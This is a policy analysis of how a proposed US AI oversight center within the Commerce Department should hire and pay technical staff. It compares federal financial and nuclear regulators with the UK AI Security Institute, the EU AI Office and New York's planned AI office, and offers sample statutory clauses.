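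The center's small size is also a practical reason to leave personnel work to the department. The Patent Office has more than 10,000 employees, the FAA more than 40,000 and FERC about 1,500. H.R. 9363 would fund about 80 people, at the $250,000 per person assumed earlier. A center of that size would waste money on its own payroll, vetting and personnel offices. It would also have to learn federal employment law while trying to meet its deadlines.

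Department control also helps keep treatment consistent across bureaus. NIST has laboratories that study AI, and other Commerce bureaus need data scientists. If the new center could hire anyone at any permitted salary, it might recruit first from these offices, and the department would gain no expertise overall. A Secretary can prevent such bidding or at least decide when it is worthwhile.

One argument for letting the regulator control its own hiring is that the person who runs the evaluations is best placed to judge whether a candidate can design one, and each additional reviewer adds delay but no technical judgment. The earlier trials of expert screening support part of this argument, because technical jobs were filled when experts decided who was qualified. The trials did not test whether removing the need for a department's approval would help.

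The more important argument is that the department's goals can conflict. Commerce exists largely to promote American business, and an AI regulator inside it might have to recommend suspending the leading product of a major American company. A Secretary who wanted to protect the company could overrule the regulator, but would have to do so openly and perhaps defend the decision in court. Leaving the evaluation team half-staffed would achieve much of the same result, and hardly anyone outside the department would notice.

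This weakens the accountability argument for complete control, because a Secretary who gives policy direction in writing is easier to hold responsible than one who delays job offers. The Patent Office's law separates policy direction from control over hiring for roughly this purpose, and Congress could do the same for AI. But control over hiring would not have prevented the reported instruction to CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, because that was a decision about the center's work.

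The three agencies show that an agency can run its own staffing inside a department for decades while the department keeps its role in policy. They do not prove that autonomy improves hiring, because their problems with turnover, training and pay continued after the Secretary lost control of appointments.

Who should control hiring depends on what the body does. For a small center that runs voluntary evaluations, department control with a deadline for hiring decisions is probably enough. A regulator that writes binding rules and supplies the evidence for emergency orders has a much stronger claim to choose its own technical staff. It can still buy payroll and other routine services from Commerce, and the Secretary can appoint its officers and direct its policy.

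### Three sample clauses

The first clause keeps the power with the Secretary but makes it harder to leave unused. It could replace the bare grant of power in H.R. 9363.

> The Secretary may appoint technical experts for the Center without following the civil service laws listed in this section. When the Director proposes a qualified candidate for a funded post, the Secretary must approve or refuse within 15 days and give written reasons for a refusal. Nobody may assign an expert to work outside the Center without the Director's consent. The Director must report all refusals and vacancies to Congress each year.

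The Secretary would still make the final decision on every hire. The written reasons would discourage refusals that the department could not defend, and the director's report would let Congress see whether jobs were unfilled because there were too few candidates or because the department did not approve them.

The second clause, which follows the Patent Office model, gives the regulator control of its staffing but leaves title 5 in place. This would suit the lawyers, administrators and policy staff whom an AI regulator can hire under the ordinary rules.

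> The Office is subject to the Secretary's policy direction. The Director decides which posts to fill within the Office's budget, appoints its employees and assigns their duties. No other official of the Department may require approval of these decisions. Title 5 applies to the Office's employees. The Secretary appoints any officer whom the Constitution does not allow the Director to appoint. The Office may buy personnel services from the Department.

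The third clause adds an exemption for a limited group of technical staff and gives the power directly to the regulator's director. It relies on the president appointing the director with the Senate's consent, so that the Secretary cannot undo the clause by firing the director.

> The Director may employ up to [number] technical experts at any one time who are exempt from the civil service laws listed in this section, and may set their pay up to [limit]. No other official of the Department may refuse, delay or condition these appointments, or move the experts to other work without the Director's consent. If a presidential order requires an agency head to approve hiring, the Director acts as the agency head for the Office. The Secretary may review the Office's regulatory decisions.

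The last sentence of this clause keeps the regulator's decisions under the authority of a Senate-confirmed department head, even if Congress later lets the director delegate some of those decisions to staff. A bill could use the second clause for most of the workforce and the third for the technical experts.

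## Setting pay for technical staff

The AI center bills would let Commerce pay the center's technical experts up to $292,300 a year, 48% above the General Schedule ceiling of $197,200. More people could then afford to take the job, but a senior researcher at a leading AI company would still give up a large share of their pay.

### The ceilings in 2026

The General Schedule caps pay at $197,200 in 2026, including the supplement for working in an expensive area. NIST's *Alternative Personnel Management System* (2026) sets the top band for scientists and engineers around Washington at $169,279 to $197,200. The band below it runs from $121,785 to $187,093.

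Some senior scientific and professional posts have a higher pay limit, and OPM controls the number of these posts. The limit is $228,000 if the agency has a certified system for appraising performance and $209,600 if it does not (Kupor, 2025, *January 2026 Pay Adjustments*).

The AI center bills cap pay at the vice president's salary under section 104 of title 3, which is officially $292,300 in 2026. The U.S. Code section *Hiring critical technical experts* already sets the same cap for 15 special positions at NIST.

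The vice president's actual salary is lower than the official rate because Congress has frozen the pay of senior political officials. *Updated Guidance* (Hinton, 2025) puts the salary at $235,100 and explains that the official rate still sets the limit for employees outside the freeze. The bills refer to compensation "payable" at the vice president's rate, which could be read as either figure. OPM uses the official rate for a similar limit elsewhere in the law, but a drafter could avoid any dispute by writing "official rate."

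The new ceiling is less generous than it looks because General Schedule staff can already receive bonuses. The America First Policy Institute says agencies can offer up to 25% of salary, or 50% with OPM's approval. A 25% bonus would give an engineer at the General Schedule ceiling another $49,300, for a total of $246,500, just under the $253,100 limit on most employees' total pay for the year.

An exempt expert on $292,300 would already be over that limit, which would probably rule out any ordinary bonus. The expert would then receive about $46,000 a year more in cash than someone on a General Schedule salary with a 25% bonus, although their salaries would differ by $95,100. The gain over a senior scientific post would be even smaller. An engineer in one of those posts on $228,000 with the same 25% bonus would receive $285,000, which is within the higher limit of $292,300 that applies under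 a certified appraisal system. Salary is still worth more than a bonus of the same size, because it counts toward a pension and doesn't need fresh approval.

A higher salary also limits what the engineer can do after leaving. A criminal law on former senior employees covers anyone with basic pay of at least $197,220, which is $20 above the General Schedule ceiling. For a year after leaving, they generally may not contact their old department on someone else's behalf to influence its decisions. This may make the higher salary less attractive to an engineer who plans to return to an AI company.

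### One engineer, three ceilings

AI companies advertise base pay for safety and security research that starts around the top of the federal range. OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026), an April job advertisement, lists $295,000 to $445,000. For research on frontier cybersecurity risks, OpenAI offers $380,000 to $500,000. Both jobs also include equity, but the advertisements do not state its value. A third-party job board lists Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* at $320,000 to $850,000.

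The America First Policy Institute cites median pay of over $500,000 for software engineers at AI companies, based on figures from the salary website Levels.fyi. Employees report their own pay to the site, and its totals usually include stock, so the median is a poor comparison for a federal salary.

Suppose an engineer has spent several years finding security weaknesses in AI systems. CAISI's Agent Security team advertised for such people in February 2026 at $121,785 to $197,200, according to a listing of NIST's *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security*. The engineer qualifies for the top band and also has an offer of $440,000 for OpenAI's cybersecurity job, the midpoint of its range. The table compares that offer with the highest salary the government could pay under each ceiling.

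| Federal ceiling | Salary | Gap in base pay | Gap as a share of private base pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Schedule or NIST's top band | $197,200 | $242,800 | 55% |
| Senior scientific post | $228,000 | $212,000 | 48% |
| AI center bills | $292,300 | $147,700 | 34% |

If the company's equity grant were worth an illustrative $200,000 a year, the three gaps would be 69%, 64% and 54% of total private pay. The true value could be far higher or lower, and the engineer might be unable to sell the shares for years.

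The bills' ceiling would close 39% of the gap in base pay, so the engineer would give up about $295,000 over a two-year stay instead of $486,000. Some people who could not accept the larger loss might accept the smaller one, particularly if they had savings from working at an AI company. Congress is unlikely to close the rest of the gap, because the midpoint of OpenAI's range is higher than the president's $400,000 salary.

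How much the bills' ceiling would help depends heavily on what else the candidate could earn. It would reduce the gap to less than 1% of base pay for someone at the bottom of OpenAI's range for misalignment research, but the gap would be 66% for someone at the top of Anthropic's range. A higher ceiling would therefore help most in hiring people whose other offers are below about $300,000, such as early-career researchers, academics and security engineers outside the leading AI companies. A regulator could build most of an evaluation team from these groups, but it would still need other ways to attract the few people who have led safety work at a frontier developer.

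The terms of the job also affect what an offer is worth. According to CAISI's notice for the Agent Security posts, the appointment may be extended for up to four years. New staff may also have to serve a one-year trial period, after which they lose the job unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them advances the public interest. A candidate could reasonably want extra pay for that risk, or prefer a lower-paid job that is more secure.

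### How the financial regulators set pay

Several financial regulators faced a similar problem competing with banks and law firms for examiners, lawyers and economists. Congress let these agencies set their own pay, and most of them get their funding from charges on the industry.

Congress passed the main law in 1989, while it was dealing with the collapse of hundreds of savings and loan institutions. The law covers the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits; the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks; and several smaller agencies. The agencies must inform one another and Congress about their pay and benefits, and "seek to maintain comparability."

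The agencies compare salary ranges for similar jobs, such as a senior bank examiner at the FDIC and one at the OCC. They adjust for location and also consider benefits such as extra retirement contributions. An agency that has fallen behind can raise its pay without OPM's approval. The law does not define comparability or name anyone to enforce it, so differences can last for years.

Congress extended the model to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2002. The SEC must consult the banking regulators and try to keep its pay and benefits comparable to theirs, and it may offer any type of benefit that they can offer. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created in 2010, has a stronger rule that requires its pay and benefits to be at least comparable to those at the Federal Reserve Board.

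These laws do not set a salary cap in dollars. The SEC has advertised jobs for attorneys with no management duties at more than $250,000, which is close to the ceiling in the AI center bills. But the agencies compare their salaries with one another's, not with those at the banks and law firms that recruit from them. If an AI regulator had to match the SEC, its staff would earn good federal salaries, but these would not rise automatically when AI companies raised theirs.

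The agencies pay for this in different ways:

- The FDIC charges banks for deposit insurance.
- The OCC charges the banks it supervises, largely according to their size.
- The CFPB draws money from the Federal Reserve up to a legal limit, which Congress cut by nearly half in 2025.
- The SEC collects fees on securities sales to offset its budget, but Congress still decides each year how much it may spend.

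Congress gave the Commodity Futures Trading Commission similar pay authority in 2002, but the commission has no comparable fee, so every raise leaves less of its annual appropriation for other spending.

The OCC is the closest precedent for an AI regulator in Commerce because it is also housed in a department, the Treasury. By law, the Comptroller appoints the staff and sets their pay outside the General Schedule, and the OCC's funding from banks does not pass through annual appropriations. The June draft would have given its AI center a similar source of money. The U.S. House text allowed fees on large frontier developers and the organizations that audit them, up to the center's costs. Far fewer companies would pay these fees than pay the OCC, so the center's income would depend more on each of them. The fees would still be small. If ten developers shared a cost of $20 million, each would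 pay $2 million, or 0.4% of $500 million, the draft's annual revenue threshold for a "large" developer.

### What happened at the SEC

About a third of the SEC's staff left between 1998 and 2000, according to a 2001 GAO report. Turnover among its attorneys, accountants and examiners was about 15% in 2000, more than twice the rate for similar jobs across the government. Staff told GAO that pay was a main reason for leaving. The SEC estimated the gap between its pay and the banking regulators' at 24% to 39%.

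Congress passed the pay law in January 2002, and the SEC moved its staff to the new scale that May. The SEC estimated the cost at about $76 million for fiscal 2003, or about $25,000 for each of its roughly 3,000 employees. The same law reduced the SEC's fees on securities transactions, which had been bringing in several times the agency's budget.

Overall turnover fell below 10% a year and generally stayed there. This fits the view that pay had been driving people out, but it does not show how much of the change came from pay, because no comparable group of SEC staff stayed on the old scale. The stock market had also fallen sharply since 2000, and law firms and banks were hiring fewer people. The accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom gave staff a reason to stay by making the SEC's work more prominent, but also a reason to leave by increasing private demand for accountants.

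Higher pay alone did not fill the SEC's vacancies. For fiscal 2003, Congress gave the agency money for more than 800 new posts, but it struggled to hire accountants, economists and examiners quickly enough. The 2002 law had changed their pay but left the competitive hiring procedures in place. In July 2003, Congress passed a second law that let the SEC hire for those occupations without following those procedures. The AI center bills avoid this mistake for technical experts because the exemption covers both their appointment and their pay.

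Higher pay also did not guarantee good management. GAO reported in 2013 that many current and former SEC employees described low morale and distrust of managers, and the SEC ranked 19th of 22 similarly sized agencies for employee satisfaction and commitment. Problems were worse at the FDIC, which also pays well above the General Schedule. In 2024, an outside review of its workplace received reports of harassment, discrimination or other misconduct from more than 500 people.

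An agency's pay structure may also affect its staff's work. In *Incentivizing Financial Regulators* (2021), Joseph Kalmenovitz studied SEC enforcement attorneys from 2002 to 2017 and found more enforcement activity among those with more to gain from a promotion. Such incentives could be useful at an agency that measures success by cases, but an AI regulator should be careful about copying them, because evaluators rewarded for finding dangerous capabilities might exaggerate what they find.

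### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does work closer to an AI safety regulator's, since its engineers review the safety of complex machines that private companies build and run. The Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC appoint staff outside the civil service laws when it considers this necessary, but generally does not let it pay them more than the General Schedule rate for a job of similar difficulty.

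The NRC's pay therefore looks much like that of an ordinary agency. In the NRC's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026), which covers the Dallas area, grade 15 reaches the $197,200 ceiling at step 8, so a senior engineer at that step gets no raise for moving up to step 9 or 10.

The NRC nevertheless grew quickly in the late 2000s, when it expected a wave of applications for new reactors. It also ranked first among large agencies for employee satisfaction in 2007, 2009 and 2010. It could offer engineers a long career in their own field, and the nuclear industry did not pay several times the federal salary. In 2023, GAO reported that the NRC had trouble hiring and keeping the specialists it needed to license advanced reactors. In 2024, Congress let the NRC appoint a limited number of exceptionally qualified people directly and offer them extra pay.

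Like the OCC, the NRC charges fees to the companies it regulates, and by law it must recover nearly all of its budget this way. Congress still appropriates the money each year, so the fees reduce the cost to taxpayers without giving the NRC control of its spending.

The NRC is evidence that freedom to appoint can be enough when private pay is not far above federal pay. The gap is much larger in AI, so the NRC's experience is more relevant to an AI regulator's inspectors, rule writers and project managers, whose skills other industries also use, than to people who have trained frontier models.

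### Cost, resentment and bidding

Raising a salary from the General Schedule ceiling to the bills' ceiling costs $95,100 a year, plus higher retirement contributions. For the 15 experts in H.R. 9363, that comes to about $1.4 million, or 7% of the center's authorized $20 million. For 40 experts, it would be $3.8 million, or 19%. These are upper limits, because a sensible director would not pay everyone the maximum. The extra pay is a moderate expense if the experts do work the center could not otherwise do, but poor value if they would have come for less.

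OPM's test for critical position pay is a useful check because it requires the higher salary to be necessary to recruit or keep the person. The AI center bills have no such test, but a director could apply one by asking each candidate for evidence of other offers and recording why a lower salary would not be enough.

The effect on colleagues is harder to estimate. An exempt expert on the maximum salary could earn 48% more than a NIST scientist at the top of band V, even if they worked on the same test. Research suggests that the scientist would mind. For *Inequality at Work* (2012), David Card, Alexandre Mas, Enrico Moretti and Emmanuel Saez told a random group of University of California employees about a website that listed their colleagues' salaries. Those who earned less than the median for their type of job in their department became less satisfied and more likely to say they would look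 for another job, while those above the median became no more satisfied. Federal salaries are also largely public, so an AI regulator could not avoid the problem by keeping its pay secret.

The expert could also earn more than the officials in charge. Hinton lists a frozen salary of $168,400 at the start of 2026 for political appointees at level III of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for top officials. Many under secretaries are paid at level III. If Congress put the new Under Secretary for AI Security at that level and kept the freeze, that official would earn less than a senior NIST engineer. By comparison, OpenAI offered $555,000 plus equity for its Head of Preparedness, who oversees its work on severe risks, according to Kalinga TV's *$555,000 salary with equity*.

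With a narrow exemption, fewer people earn more than their colleagues, but those colleagues are more likely to resent each difference. A separate pay scale for the whole regulator, like the OCC's, avoids this problem within the regulator but creates a pay gap with the rest of the department. The Treasury has had such a gap for decades, which suggests that a department can manage one. The gap may be harder to manage for an AI center inside NIST, because its staff would work beside NIST's own AI researchers every day, whereas OCC staff mostly supervise banks.

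A better-paid center might also recruit from NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the intelligence agencies. The comparability rule for financial regulators exists partly to stop agencies from outbidding each other for staff. GAO found in 2007 that few employees had moved between financial regulators in any year since 1990. This may mean that the rule works, or that most people who leave a regulator want to leave government. Congress could require an AI regulator to share its pay data with other agencies that employ AI specialists, which would cost little and let them spot a bidding war early.

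### Mission and access

Some people accept lower pay for work they believe in. The America First Policy Institute says many top AI researchers choose an employer for its mission, its ideology or its start-up atmosphere. The UK's AI Security Institute has recruited senior people from leading AI companies on government salaries. A government evaluator may also be able to test unreleased models from several competing developers and compare the results with classified intelligence, work that no company can offer.

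Critics worry that higher pay could attract people who care less about the mission. Field experiments on public jobs give mixed results. In *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013), Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi randomly varied the advertised salary across recruitment sites for a regional development program in Mexico. The higher salary, 5,000 pesos a month instead of 3,750, attracted more able applicants with no sign of weaker public motivation. It also raised the share who accepted a job offer by about 15 percentage points.

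Erika Deserranno's *Financial Incentives as Signals* (2019) reports a less encouraging result from Uganda, where she varied what applicants expected to earn in a new community health job. Higher expected earnings attracted more applicants but discouraged the most socially motivated, who stayed longer and performed better. Neither experiment involved people who could earn $440,000 elsewhere, so both are weak evidence of the effect's size in AI. The Ugandan result may still be relevant to a new regulator, because applicants who know little about a job can infer from its pay what the work is like.

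Mission and access also depend on decisions outside a pay clause's control. An evaluator who took a large pay cut to publish independent findings would lose much of the reason for taking the job if the department stopped publication, as it reportedly did at CAISI. No salary within the bills' ceiling would make up for that loss to someone with an offer from a leading AI company. For these candidates, a firm right to test models and publish results might be worth more than another $50,000 in salary.

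### A sample pay clause

The following text could fill in the pay limit left blank in the earlier sample clause for a director who appoints technical experts.

> The Director may set the basic pay of technical experts up to the official annual rate for the Vice President, even if Congress has frozen the salary the Vice President receives. Bonuses may raise an expert's total pay for a year to [limit], despite section 5307 of title 5. For each salary above the General Schedule ceiling, the Director must record why a lower salary would not recruit or keep the expert. The Director must share pay data each year with other agencies that employ AI specialists and seek comparable pay for similar work.

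The sentence on bonuses matters most for experts near the top of the pay range, who probably could not receive a recruitment bonus without it. Congress could set the limit above the vice president's rate for a few posts without raising everyone's basic pay.

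## How AI oversight bodies elsewhere are staffed

The UK's AI Security Institute offers technical staff up to £145,000 a year. That is about $193,000 (at the exchange rate used in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*), slightly less than the General Schedule ceiling that the AI center bills would lift. The institute still attracts researchers who could work for AI companies, so it is worth asking how much an oversight body can do under ordinary civil service law.

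### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government set up the institute in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, soon renamed it the AI Safety Institute, and gave it its present name in 2025. It tests advanced models with the developers' cooperation and cannot order a company to change or withdraw one. It has no statute of its own, and most of its employees are civil servants. It was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the prime minister broke up that department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work, according to that office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

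By law, UK departments must choose civil servants on merit after a fair and open competition. An independent regulator, the Civil Service Commission, enforces this through its Recruitment Principles, which allow some exceptions. One lets a department appoint someone temporarily, normally for up to two years, without a competition. Another covers secondments, in which a company or university lends the government an employee.

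The AI Safety Institute used the exceptions early, advertising a 12-to-24-month post in 2024 as "Temporary (not fair and open)." The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) includes a head of testing whom the institute appointed for 24 months under the temporary exception. The Commission publishes these lists every six months, with most appointees' names, job titles and lengths of appointment. The Commission counts a secondment as an exception even if the person won an open competition, so the lists overstate how often the institute avoided open competition.

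The Civil Service Commission also helped the institute design a faster way to compete for specialists. Kate Owen, the Commission's chief executive, says in its *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) that this meant applying the principles flexibly without lowering standards. She was describing her own organization's work, so her account is better evidence that the rules allow flexibility than that the results were good.

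The institute deals with pay by adding a technical allowance to a civil service salary. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a vacancy notice for researchers and engineers, gives these figures:

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
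| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The notice places the job outside the pay framework for government digital and data specialists because the job requires deep expertise in frontier AI. The allowance makes up between 39% and 50% of total pay. The government contributes 28.97% of base salary to the employee's pension and nothing on the allowance. For someone at level 7, this saves the government about £20,400 a year compared with paying the whole £145,000 as salary, but leaves the employee with a smaller pension.

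The totals have not kept up with inflation. The 2024 notice offered £105,000 to £135,000 for levels 5 and 6, the same range as now. Base salaries have risen since then, and the institute has reduced the allowance by the same amount, so staff at those levels have gained pension contributions but no extra cash.

Central government also still has a say in what the institute pays. In *Deputy Director Talent & Operations*, a job notice, the AI Safety Institute sought someone to run its recruitment who was comfortable with Treasury processes and central personnel frameworks. In *AISI Pay and Reward Lead*, the AI Security Institute sought an employee to help make progress on senior pay and technical allowances, so a separate allowance evidently had not settled the question of pay.

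The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, according to its *Careers* page, while other staff must meet the usual civil service nationality rules. Security vetting can still exclude recent arrivals, because the two lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK and the highest usually requires ten. Not every role needs clearance, so the institute can hire foreign researchers for work that does not involve classified material.

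Technical applicants to the AI Security Institute submit a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests, such as a coding exercise, and have two to four interviews. This resembles the expert screening that worked in the US trials. The institute runs this process within the civil service rules, and its *Research Scientist* notice lists all the selection criteria in advance, as the Commission requires.

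The New York Times reported in 2026 that the institute had roughly 100 employees, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. That figure includes policy and operations staff, so the institute must have fewer researchers and engineers than that. The newspaper put the government's total backing at £360 million. In October the government pledged another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

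Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, gives the institute's annual budget as about £66 million. If all 100 employees earned the top salary, their pay and pension contributions would total about £16.7 million before payroll taxes, or a quarter of that budget. The institute can therefore pay its experts and still have most of its budget left for computing, grants and other costs.

### UK regulators outside the civil service

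The UK has often put regulators with binding powers outside the civil service. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, is a company limited by guarantee, which has no shareholders. Ofcom, the communications regulator, is a corporation that Parliament created by statute. Both employ their own staff, who are not civil servants, though ministers choose the chairs of their boards. Both get most of their money from the industries they regulate.

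This changes hiring more than the institute's exceptions do. The Civil Service Commission has no role in appointments, and the civil service nationality rules do not apply, although a foreign recruit still needs the right to work in the UK. The FCA can offer a permanent contract to a banker it has approached directly, whereas a department that hired someone without a competition could normally offer a contract of only two years. Ordinary employment and equality law still applies, and both bodies choose to advertise most of their jobs.

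The regulators also set their own pay scales. An FCA manager who needs a specialist in trading algorithms can offer a salary within the FCA's range, without presenting half of it as an allowance. But the firms that pay the fees can object to higher costs, and members of Parliament regularly question the top salaries. FCA staff also went on strike in 2022 over changes to their pay and bonuses.

The legal form also protects staffing from reorganizations. When the prime minister broke up the science department, responsibility for online safety policy moved to the culture department. Employees of Ofcom, which enforces the online safety law, kept the same employer, while the AI institute's staff moved to a new department because they had worked for the old one.

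Even if Congress called an AI regulator a corporation, the statute would still have to exempt its staff from the hiring and pay rules, because Title 5 counts government corporations as executive agencies. The Appointments Clause would also still apply to anyone with significant authority to regulate companies.

### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office has the enforcement powers that the UK institute lacks, and it is part of a large civil service. The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the office by a decision of January 24, 2024, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). It is part of the directorate-general for communications networks, content and technology, which is roughly equivalent to a department. The office has no legal personality, so its staff work for the Commission.

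The Staff Regulations and a companion set of conditions for other employees govern the Commission's hiring. They divide staff into three main groups:

- **Officials** have permanent posts, usually after passing an open competition run by the European Personnel Selection Office (EPSO).
- **Temporary agents** fill budgeted posts for a limited time, on the same pay scale as officials.
- **Contract agents** work outside the list of permanent posts, on a separate and generally lower scale.

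The European Personnel Selection Office's hiring competitions can take a year or more. In 2020 the European Court of Auditors found them better suited to large intakes of generalists than to small groups of specialists. The Commission has therefore relied heavily on contract agents for technical work on AI. It can hire them sooner but cannot offer them a permanent career.

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises about 40 contract agent posts for 2027. The recruits would include AI specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, all working on enforcement of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Contracts start at one year and can run to six in total. The Commission may postpone or cancel the recruitment, depending on the 2027 budget.

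A machine-learning engineer who wants one of these jobs must be an EU citizen, know one official EU language thoroughly and have a satisfactory knowledge of a second. The engineer registers in EPSO's database and sends an expression of interest to the AI Office. When a vacancy opens, managers search the database for the best matches and invite them to an interview, a computer-based multiple-choice test or both. Candidates must pass the test before the Commission can hire them, and passing does not guarantee an offer. Managers have more choice than they would with a ranked US certificate, but they learn little from the general test about whether a candidate can evaluate a frontier model.

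The Commission would hire the technical specialists in function group IV, the highest for contract agents. Its grades run from 13 to 18, and recruits start in grade 13, 14 or 16, depending on qualifications and experience. The law fixes the salary for each grade and step, so a manager cannot raise it to match a company's offer. The call for applicants mentions no allowance for AI skills. EU staff pay an EU tax instead of national income tax on their salaries, and many who move from another country receive an expatriation allowance, so their gross salaries are hard to compare with American or British ones.

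The EU AI Office has grown slowly. When the Commission presented it in 2024, it described a staff of more than 140, according to EUbusiness. A year later the office had just over 125, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The Commission had recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024 and had attracted people from Google and the UK institute. But it had not yet hired a head for the AI safety unit or a lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's job had closed the previous December.

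By 2026 the EU's AI Office had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. On August 2 that year it gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that 71 people then worked in the two units most involved, one for regulation and compliance and the other for the safety of the most advanced models. The 71 include lawyers and policy staff as well as engineers.

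The 40 new contract agents would bring the two units to 111 if nobody left. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Commission had two years between the AI Act's entry into force and the start of its enforcement powers, yet it set the deadline for this recruitment round five weeks after those powers began. The 2027 jobs would start almost four months after that deadline at the earliest.

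### New York's office in the Department of Financial Services

New York's arrangement will be closer to the Commerce proposals. The state's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, creates an AI office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The office will report to the department's superintendent and can write regulations. It will receive reports of serious safety incidents, normally within 72 hours, and summaries of developers' assessments of the risks from using their own models internally.

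The act solves the funding problem better than the FRONTIER Act. The department will divide the full cost of running the program, including indirect costs such as shared administration, among large frontier developers. A developer must pay its share to operate a frontier model in the state.

The act, however, has no provisions on hiring. It does not name a director, set a minimum number of technical staff or exempt anyone from the state's civil service and pay rules, so those rules apply by default. The legislature could not lift all of them, because New York's constitution requires the state to appoint civil servants on merit, through competitive examinations as far as practicable. The state can still fill some jobs without an examination when testing is impracticable, and the department could try to do this for AI experts.

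The superintendent will control staffing because the office has no appointing power. That may help at first, since the department already has lawyers and examiners who know how to supervise companies. It could also lead the superintendent to fill the office with people who understand compliance reports but cannot tell whether a model evaluation was sound.

### Comparing the cases

| Body | Legal form | Technical pay | Staff in 2026 |
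|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Part of a government department | £65,000–£145,000 for most offers, including allowance | Roughly 100 in total |
| FCA and Ofcom | Separate bodies outside the civil service | Each sets its own scale | Not comparable, because their duties are much wider |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission | Fixed scale; new contract specialists start in grade 13, 14 or 16 | 140 in total, 71 of them in the two main enforcement units |
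| New York's AI office | Part of a state department | State pay rules, by default | The act sets no number |

These totals all include non-technical staff and don't measure how fast each body hires. The UK institute grew from a very small start to roughly 100 people in about three years. The Commission built the AI Office partly from existing teams, so its larger total doesn't mean it recruited faster. A fair comparison of speed would need the number of days between approving a vacancy and the new employee's first day, for similar technical jobs in each place.

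The UK case weakens the claim that an oversight body cannot recruit good AI researchers without lifting the General Schedule ceiling, because the UK institute hires them for less under civil service law. But companies in London generally pay less than those in San Francisco, so the same salary is more competitive there. The institute also has a much larger budget than CAISI, early access to unreleased models and permission to publish. Any of these could explain its success better than its hiring exceptions or its allowance.

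The institute's mission may also attract different people. Many researchers would rather test models than build a legal case against a developer, which is part of the AI Office's job. If the UK gave the institute power to block a product, the institute might need more lawyers and investigators, and some companies might be less willing to share their models with it. Therefore, neither the institute's recruiting record nor the AI Office's slow growth shows how a Commerce regulator would do under the same rules.

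Congress could copy the institute's nationality rule more easily than its budget or labor market. A bill could let the regulator hire noncitizens for technical work that needs no security clearance, but it would also have to override the limits on such hiring in the annual spending laws.

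## Safeguards to keep: merit selection, job protection and conflicts of interest

An exemption from competitive hiring removes a source of delay, but it also removes an obstacle to patronage. If Congress words the exemption loosely, it can also take away employees' right to appeal a dismissal, a right that has almost no effect on how fast an agency hires.

### Open competition, veterans' preference and bargaining

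The hiring clause in H.R. 9363 would let the Secretary of Commerce fill all 15 exempt posts without advertising them, so the Secretary could give them to campaign staff with science degrees. Complaints about unfair hiring usually come from rejected applicants, and if the posts aren't advertised, there might be no rejected applicants to complain.

Title 5's list of prohibited personnel practices would still apply to most exempt posts. It bans choosing staff for their politics and punishing whistleblowers, among other things, but it protects less against favoritism. Nobody can appeal simply because an agency breached a merit system principle. The list bans actions that break a law or rule implementing the principles, but a hiring exemption sets many of those rules aside. If a bill restates the principles, it should also add at least one concrete procedure, such as ten days' public notice and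 a written assessment of each finalist by two people who know the work.

Recent federal practice gives some reason for this caution. The Merit Hiring Plan's essay question about advancing the president's priorities appeared in more than 70,000 job announcements. According to Common Dreams' *Federal Court Blocks Trump's 'Loyalty Question' on Civil Service Job Applications*, a federal judge in Massachusetts has blocked the question but did not stop agencies from using answers they already had. He found that the unions were likely to show that the question violated applicants' free-speech rights.

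The administration has also hired political appointees under Schedule G, a new category for policy posts that OPM had not yet written into its regulations (Newhouse, 2026, *Trump quietly hired political appointees under a new job classification*). A president who can use Schedule G does not need a technical exemption to place supporters in an AI center. But the exempt posts could pay more, and nobody would have to label the people hired into them as political appointees.

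Congress could keep a light form of veterans' preference. The White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (June 2026), an order on policy posts, tells agencies to follow the principle of veteran preference "as far as administratively feasible." Under that rule, an AI center would choose the veteran when two candidates were about equal, but would not have to hire a veteran who was the weaker engineer. Restating the preference in the bill would also avoid opposition from veterans' organizations.

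Most federal employees can form unions and bargain over working conditions, and a clause limited to appointment and pay leaves that right in place. The president can still remove it, because Title 5 lets the president exclude agencies that mainly do intelligence or national security work. President Trump has used this power to ban bargaining at most agencies (Wagner (2026), in *Unions ask for injunction restoring collective bargaining at Defense*). In August 2025 he added the part of the Patent Office that examines patents. An office that tests whether models can help with weapons or cyberattacks would be a more obvious candidate for exclusion than patent examiners.

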